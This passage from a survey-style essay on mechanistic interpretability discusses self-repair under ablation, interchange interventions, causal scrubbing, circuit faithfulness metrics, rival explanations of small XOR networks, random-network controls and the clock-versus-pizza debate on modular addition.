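Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit, ignoring anything later parts of the model do in response. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and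 varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the cause is that a model rescales its running list of numbers to a standard size before producing logits. Removing a head tends to make the numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough.

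Another cause is that later neurons often cancel part of an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, although it looks as if it is compensating for the missing head.

Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that it is this kind of cancellation. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. Instead of simply removing the neurons that carry most of the verdict, they adjusted the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They found that the contribution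 of a later part $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

For example, if $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3, the part contributes −2 in a normal run, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is inverted. In an ordinary ablation, the part would seem to switch from hindering to helping, although it follows the same rule throughout. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two intermediate strengths reasonably well.

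This is good evidence that much self-repair is opposition that was already present, but weaker evidence that all of it is. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, whereas Rushing and Nanda studied heads on ordinary text. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes, but the other three did not.

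An ablation measures how the rest of the network performs without a part, which may not reflect what the part was contributing. The same problem occurs in biology. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, while birds with permanent damage to the region recovered.

Rushing and Nanda argue that researchers can usually find a circuit despite partial self-repair. They only need to sort parts into important and unimportant, and the differences in importance are usually too large for partial repair to change the sorting. That seems right for most heads, but the argument fails for heads near the borderline and where the repair is nearly complete, as with the Name Movers.

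### Testing what a part does

We can measure a head's effect accurately and still know little about its role. The Name Movers might raise the score of "Mary" because they copy whatever name they attend to, or because they respond to some other property of indirect objects. Wang and colleagues tested the copying hypothesis with two predictions. The first was that the more a head attends to a name, the more it should raise that name's score, and the correlation was above 0.81. The second was that the head should copy names in general. To test this, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them in over 95% of cases for the Name Movers and under 20% for an average head.

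The proposed algorithm eliminates whichever name occurs twice, so it also predicts that the model will make more mistakes if "Mary" is repeated as well. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the figure to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so it supports the general idea of eliminating duplicates more than it supports any particular head's role.

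A role found on one task may not carry over to another. Researchers knew induction heads for copying the word that followed the current word's last occurrence, but in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, their output mainly indicates a position.

Causal abstraction turns this kind of prediction into a general procedure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates it with a small network that correctly adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then adds $z$, and that a neuron called L3 holds $S$. The test goes as follows:

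1. Run the hypothesised algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. Here $S$ is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. Now $S$ is 9 and the answer is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace $S$ with the 9 from the source. The answer becomes 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Do the same in the network, by copying L3's activation from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds $S$.

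Researchers call step 4 an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a precise prediction. Suppose L3 actually holds $y + z$, and another neuron holds $x$. The network would still add perfectly, but after the swap it would output 1 + 11 = 12, so the hypothesis would fail.

One swap can succeed by luck, so researchers try many. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network agree:

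$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \,\in\, X} \mathbb{1}\big[\, H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b) \,\big]$$

$X$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base input and $s$ is the source input. $H_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on the base when its variable $V$ is set to the value it has on the source. $N_{L \leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when location $L$ is set to the value it has on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if not. If they agree on every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable. When the input set is large, researchers test a random sample of pairs.

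Geiger and colleagues describe a network that fails this test even though it gives the right output for all four combinations of its two inputs. The network outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. The hypothesis is that one hidden neuron represents the first input and another represents the second. But each neuron also responds slightly to the other input, and the network needs these small contributions to reach its threshold. Some swaps remove these contributions, so 6 of the 32 swaps give the wrong answer and the accuracy is 81.25%.

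*MIB* (2025), a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same measure. But as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test, and the choice can greatly affect the score. In the addition example, suppose L3 holds $y + z$. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the false hypothesis that it holds $x + y$ scores only 6.7%. If the first and third digits are equal in every test input, it scores 100%. Even with well-chosen inputs, a perfect score does not prove that every other algorithm would fail.

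### Testing how the parts fit together

Several heads with known roles might form a chain or do the same job in parallel, and telling these apart usually takes several removals. Hu and colleagues describe a region on each side of the mouse brain that shows similar activity while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the preparation period. Each side could apparently restore the other, which no single removal would have revealed.

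Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a whole circuit. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is switched off. They switch a head off by setting its activation to its average over the sentences with three names, because setting it to zero would also remove constant information that later parts may rely on, such as the fact that a name should come next.

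**Faithfulness** requires the circuit $C$ to perform about as well as the model $M$, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. The difference was 0.46 and $F(M)$ was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. One of them is perfectly faithful but is only half of the explanation. To catch this, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts $K$ from the circuit and from the model, and require

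$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every $K$ within the circuit. In the imaginary case, if $K$ is the whole of the first circuit, nothing remains of the explanation while the model carries on working. Testing every $K$ is impossible in practice, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when the researchers searched deliberately for bad subsets, they found one with a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, as they acknowledged.

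**Minimality** requires every part to be needed. For each part $v$ there should be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a substantial difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every part made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is not a demanding threshold.

A simpler circuit, which left out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. By faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation, but removing components at random quickly showed that it was incomplete.

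Later work defines these terms differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), faithfulness is a fraction, where 0 is the performance with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's performance. A circuit is complete if removing it does as much damage as removing everything. This amounts to running Wang and colleagues' test only with $K$ set to the entire circuit. It takes much less compute and would catch the imaginary duplicate, but it could miss problems that appear only when part of the circuit is removed.

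Causal scrubbing tests the roles and the connections at once. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* explains it with a network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and part D checks whether either answer was yes. The third number and part C are irrelevant. The procedure is:

1. Choose an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
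2. Work backwards from the output. For each part in the hypothesis, choose a random input that should give that part the same value, and use it to compute the part's activation. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. For everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from a random input.
4. Repeat this for many inputs and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

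An interchange intervention usually changes the output, and the hypothesis has to predict how. Causal scrubbing instead makes as many swaps as possible at once, using only those that should not matter if the hypothesis is correct, and produces one score for the whole explanation.

Redwood Research tried this test on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. An explanation that made broad claims about three heads and described two of them in detail recovered 88% of the model's performance. Describing only the third in detail recovered 84%, and describing all three in detail lowered the figure to 72%. In a small language model, the usual account of induction heads recovered 35%. The figure rose to 86% when the researchers revised the account to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some further routes for information. The simple account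 in which an induction head finds the previous "seven" and copies "lamp" is therefore incomplete, at least for that model.

The method cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, which is also why the addition test was misleading when the first and third digits were equal. It can also make an explanation look better because it omits something. For example, Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right answer, so an explanation that ignores them may appear to account for more of the model's performance than it does.

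Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples, and recommended judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of small networks doing modular arithmetic had held up quite well. Shlegeris also admitted he didn't know how to interpret a score like 50%, which could mean that an explanation is mostly wrong or that it lacks some minor details. Comparisons seem more useful than absolute scores. The rise from 35% to 86% shows that the revised account of induction is better, even if it's unclear how good an explanation that scores 86% is.

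### Does the result hold under other conditions?

The IOI circuit's 87% is an average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the score for individual prompts and found some far above 100% and others below zero. An average can look good because overshooting on some prompts offsets undershooting on others. The circuit also did consistently better when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary…") than when it came second.

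Reproducing the model's mistakes is a harder test. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether the IOI circuit chooses the same name as GPT-2 small on each prompt. It did so on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right but only 15.2% of those it gets wrong, and on the rest of the errors it gave the correct name. Errors are so rare on this task that they barely affect the average agreement across all prompts. In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes in 26,000 prompts, so a rule that always named the right person would agree with the model 99% of the time without explaining how it works.

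The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce also have a mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the circuit, it reproduced 75.1% of the errors on new prompts, up from 14.2%, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' original circuit is still a reasonable account of how the model does the task, which is what they set out to explain, but it leaves out a good deal of what the model does on these prompts, including when it fails.

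Moving to another model raises a different problem, since the same heads don't exist there. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the heads that carried it out changed. They recommend checking which level of description still holds when conditions change. The early evidence for IOI was mixed. In the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a few heads that directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to either name.

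### How much depends on the method?

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to cut parts or connections, what to replace them with, which tokens to ablate at, whether to start from a normal or an altered input, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else.

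These choices moved the IOI score far from 87%. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the typical score well above 100%. The score fell when activations were replaced with those from another prompt instead of an average, and when ablation was applied at every token instead of only the tokens outside the circuit's specification. It also depended on whether percentages were calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%.

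The choice of metric has a similar effect. Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared logit differences with probabilities, and random noise with activations from another prompt. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that patching results vary with both choices. For example, if ablating a part lowers the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally, the probability of "Mary" falls but the logit difference stays the same, so the part appears to matter only when the metric is probability.

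Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x". They understand it completely because a compiler built it from a known program. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so by this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Replacing it with zero breaks the program, so by that test the connection is part of the circuit. Both results are correct because they answer different questions. Similarly, zero ablation suits someone studying how GPT-2 decides to output a name at all, and mean ablation suits someone studying only how it chooses between the names.

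This answer works for some of the choices but not all of them. Researchers' questions about GPT-2 don't depend on whether they average before or after taking percentages, or on how many sentences they average over, which also shifted the score. These choices are sources of error that researchers should report and try to reduce.

Redwood Research argues that the best replacement for a part's output is generally its activation on other inputs. Calling a part irrelevant usually means that the way its output varies with the input doesn't matter for the task, not that the model would work with zeros in its place. An average can also be a value that never occurs. If a neuron is always either 0 or 10, for example, its mean might be 5. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) still relies on mean ablation, and acknowledges that even part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test,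 was much harder to satisfy. As a partial safeguard, the paper also checks that removing the circuit destroys the model's performance.

Another safeguard is to repeat an experiment with several kinds of ablation, as some recent studies do. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that had learned "off-by-one addition" from examples in its prompt, so that it answered 7 to 3 + 3. Ablating certain heads reduced its accuracy on this task to 0% and raised its accuracy on normal addition to 100%. This happened with all three kinds of ablation the researchers tried, so the result does not depend on which kind is best. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

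Other work uses formal statistical tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, contain most of what produces it and include nothing unnecessary. Two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes tests that stay valid no matter when a researcher stops collecting data. These tests guard against trying swaps until the score looks good, but they cannot correct for a set of swaps that was too easy to begin with.

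## Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Two incompatible explanations can both get perfect scores on the same test, even in a network of four neurons. Exclusive-or (XOR) is the rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose a network computes it from inputs $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, using the neurons

$$A = \text{ReLU}(x-y),\quad B = \text{ReLU}(y-x),\quad C = \text{ReLU}(x+y),\quad D = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

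and answers "true" if the total $A + B + C - 2D$ is above 0.5.

| $x$ | $y$ | A | B | C | D | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | true |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

One researcher thinks that A and B produce the network's answer. A fires when only $x$ is true, B fires when only $y$ is true, and either is enough to make the answer "true". To test this, she sets C and D to zero, and the network still gets all four inputs right. Her colleague thinks that C and D produce the answer. C fires when at least one input is true, and D cancels it when both are. He sets A and B to zero, and the network again gets all four inputs right.

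Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if only one candidate fits the evidence and meets the criteria for success. Here six candidates do, because six of the 16 possible sets of neurons reproduce the network's answers. Preferring small circuits still leaves two candidates, A with B and C with D, because they are the same size.

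Wang and colleagues' completeness test would detect the problem, because the network still works without A and B. But this is easy to see in a network built by hand, and the example doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained networks or whether a stricter test always solves it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check a vast number of possible explanations by brute force. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They tried both of the field's usual strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

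The circuit-first strategy began by running every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted. This turned up 85 circuits that made no mistakes. The next step was to look for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations because someone has to decide which activations count as "true". Suppose a neuron computes $2x + y$ on binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. If activations above 0.5 count as true, the neuron computes OR. With a threshold of 1.5 it copies $x$, and with a threshold of 2.5 it computes AND.

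For the algorithm-first strategy, they took two of the many logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula. By this test, the network runs both algorithms in several places.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Some of the six sets in the four-neuron example differ only by a neuron that never changes the answer, and many of the 85 circuits may differ in similarly minor ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states formally that unless a circuit has to be minimal, adding a variable that contributes nothing produces another faithful circuit. Méloux and colleagues did exclude some trivial variants, such as readings that only swap 0 and 1. Two different algorithms both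 achieved perfect scores, which is much harder to dismiss than the size of the totals.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. This gives some hope that networks trained on many tasks allow fewer rival explanations, but language models are also vastly larger.

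Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the full network has at least 3,209 working circuits if it has any.

### Does this happen in language models?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. A large model contains so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between these outputs don't change the answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist, but not that the usual methods would find them.

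*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It tests every subset of the small groups of neurons that researchers present as the cause of a model's answer, using pretrained models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Whether such a group is unique may therefore vary between prompts, even within one model.

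Researchers' choices also affect which circuit they find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same mechanism. One important choice is the direction of activation patching. Researchers can copy activations from an altered run into a normal one to see what breaks the behaviour (noising), or from a normal run into an altered one to see what restores it (denoising). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that when parts work in parallel, denoising finds all of them but noising finds only the output. When every part is necessary, the reverse is true.

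The XOR network shows why. Suppose the normal input is $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and the altered input is $x = 0$, $y = 0$. Noising either A or C lowers the total from 2 to 1, which still gives "true", so neither seems to matter. But copying either one from the normal run into the altered run raises the total from 0 to 1 and restores "true", so denoising finds both. Running both experiments takes little effort and can detect parallel circuits like these.

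### When the test does the work

Interchange interventions are usually stricter than ablations, but researchers can make them too easy to pass. In the previous section's addition example, the researcher swapped the activation of a single neuron. A large network may represent one variable across many neurons, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They then swap some of those numbers. They usually train the map to make the swaps succeed. Most studies use linear maps to look for variables along directions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

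Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, the test is trivial. For any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions, some alignment map makes the two agree on every swap. The assumptions are:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, as one could with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
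3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose the hypothesis is again that a network adds $x + y$ and then adds $z$, but the network actually works another way. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute $x$, $y$ and $z$ from them, calculate $x + y$ itself and output the result as one of the network's variables. After the swap, the map has to convert its list of variables back into activations. If the hypothesis predicts an output of 14, the third assumption guarantees that some activations produce 14. The map can return those activations, so the swap succeeds, but only because the map has done the addition.

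The second assumption is essential. If the layer contained only $x$ and $y + z$, the inputs [1, 3, 5] and [1, 5, 3] would produce the same activations, and no map could recover $x + y$. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy this assumption if we ignore rounding. They acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can each fail in some settings.

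They then tested whether such maps can be learned in practice, using Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Their hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest model starts to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage. A model with random weights has no method for choosing names, so the perfect score must come from the map.

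### Dead salmon and random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely run their methods on networks like these. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

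The paper collects similar results, including those of Sutter and Méloux, for almost every kind of interpretability method. In one of the experiments it reports, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer. But when the experimenters repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, they could not statistically distinguish the trained model from the random ones at any layer. This is probably because words like "awful" reveal the sentiment, and some trace of each word survives even random processing.

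Other probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a Pythia model's activations. The model's representations of individual tokens, before any layer processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was clear by the last layers. So the model's layers do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

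Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. An AI model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from trained and random networks scored about equally well.

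However, the trained and random models had different features. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they had become more abstract, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A feature that fires only on the word "the" is easy to describe, and the description may be accurate even in a random network. A high score is therefore not evidence that the network learned the feature.

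*The Dead Salmons* offers a simple test for this. Run the same method on the real network and on several random ones, then calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random networks}}$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. The random networks test the rival hypothesis that the result has nothing to do with training. Other controls test other rival hypotheses. For example, randomising only some layers tests whether the result depends on them.

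The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as something researchers estimate from data, as they might estimate the effect of a drug. They should state three things in advance: which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

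Here $q$ is a question drawn from the stated set, $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over questions. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. If several tie for the lowest error, researchers should report all of them. If researchers have too little data to be sure of the errors, they should report a range of plausible explanations, much as clinical researchers report a confidence interval.

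In the XOR network, all six sets have zero error if we only ask what the network answers on each input. We can also ask about interventions, such as what the network would answer if both inputs were 0 but A were set to 1. The total would be 1, so the network would answer "true". An explanation that names only C and D fails this test because it predicts no change. Setting C to 1 in the same way rules out the explanation that names only A and B. When we test every neuron this way, the only explanation that passes is the one with all four, in which the network computes XOR in two ways at once.

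Adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, because an explanation that already has errors can't become perfect. But nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidates in a large network, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Researchers could also still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers would be able to see that they had. Beating random networks is a weak test too, since two incompatible explanations could both do it.

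### Clocks and pizzas

In networks trained on modular addition, measurements did separate two explanations of the same behaviour, though researchers now dispute what the difference means. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do it with 113 numbers instead of 12, and concluded that the network works roughly as follows:

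1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points in a way that adds their angles, using the trigonometric identity $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$ and its counterpart for sines.
3. It gives each possible answer a score that is highest when the answer's angle matches the total.

The network does this on five circles, and the distance between consecutive numbers differs from circle to circle. The scores from the five circles add up at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. A formula based on this algorithm accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies that set these distances reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

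In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that similar networks can reach perfect accuracy with a different algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, then works out which slice of the circle contains that point. On an ordinary clock face, 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 11 + 5 all make 4, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre.

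The pizza has a weakness, which is that opposite numbers such as 11 and 5 have their midpoint exactly at the centre. So do 1 and 7, which add up to 8, so the network cannot tell the two sums apart. It copes by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the scores from one circle are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

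where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers, or 30° on an ordinary clock face. The clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs. The pizza gives it 1 for 2 + 2, 0.87 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 11 + 5.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Their "distance irrelevance" measure is 0 if the right answer's score depends only on the gap between the two numbers, and close to 1 if the gap hardly matters. It was 0.17 for their example of a pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. They also measured how similarly the output responds to a small change in each number's representation. The responses should match in the pizza algorithm, because it uses only the sum of the two points. In the clock algorithm, which multiplies coordinates, the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in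 the clock network.

The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. Attention can multiply, so ordinary transformers tended to learn the clock algorithm, while networks whose attention was fixed at a constant tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers represented numbers on circles. The rest used neither algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues left the ones they did use for future study.

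Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined the first-layer neurons of Zhong's two example networks in groups rather than one at a time. In both networks, the neurons' values before the ReLU form a flat disc, the shape expected of a pizza. The neurons in the clock network were also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

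*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clocks and pizzas, despite their low-level differences, share an algorithm at a higher level. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several groups together single out one. This resembles using the Chinese Remainder Theorem to identify a number from its remainders after several divisions.

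The networks have the same disc in their first layers, which is good evidence that they have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But their outputs still differ, because one network's scores depend much more on the gap between the numbers. Whether that makes them different algorithms depends partly on how much detail an algorithm includes. The difference matters for predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain gaps, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the gap.

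### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation only has to be useful for predicting or controlling a network. This standard works for prediction, since either half of the XOR network predicts its answers perfectly. It works less well for control. Someone who believed that A and B alone computed XOR might delete them to stop the network from computing it, but the network's outputs would not change. *The Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness needs a random control, because without one, an artefact can pass.

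Another reply is that different purposes call for different explanations. This fits modular addition, where the circles and the remainders may well describe one process at two levels. It doesn't fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose and the type of explanation fixed and still found rivals. They point out that physicists accept something similar, since the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. That seems harmless because no experiment could favour one over the other. Rival circuits usually predict different results for some intervention, as the two halves of the XOR network do, so researchers should look for the experiment that separates them. This matters most to anyone who believes, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, that a network contains one true explanation.

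Researchers could also require an explanation to work on new inputs, which is a good defence against overly flexible maps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests it had memorised names instead of finding a variable in the model. But this requirement cannot distinguish between explanations that agree on every input. For example, XOR has only four inputs, and both halves of the network get all four right.

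Finally, researchers could allow only simple alignment maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as expected if they were detecting something the model had learned. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may do part of the task. Restricting the maps would not help with Méloux's rival circuits, which were found without an alignment map. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear maps could miss. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit they cannot formally justify the preference. For now, a high score with a linear map is good evidence only where there is independent reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

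## Which parts should an explanation name?

An explanation of how Meta's open language model Llama-3.1-8B continues a sentence after "an" could name six neurons, a few directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, or just "layers 2 to 14". Philosophers of mechanism have no agreed rule for choosing between parts, so researchers have to judge them by what they want from an explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) look for parts that people can understand one at a time and that together explain what the network does. These aims often conflict. A whole layer contributes to almost everything a model does but has no short description, while a single neuron may be easy to describe but contribute very little.

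### Heads, layers and subspaces

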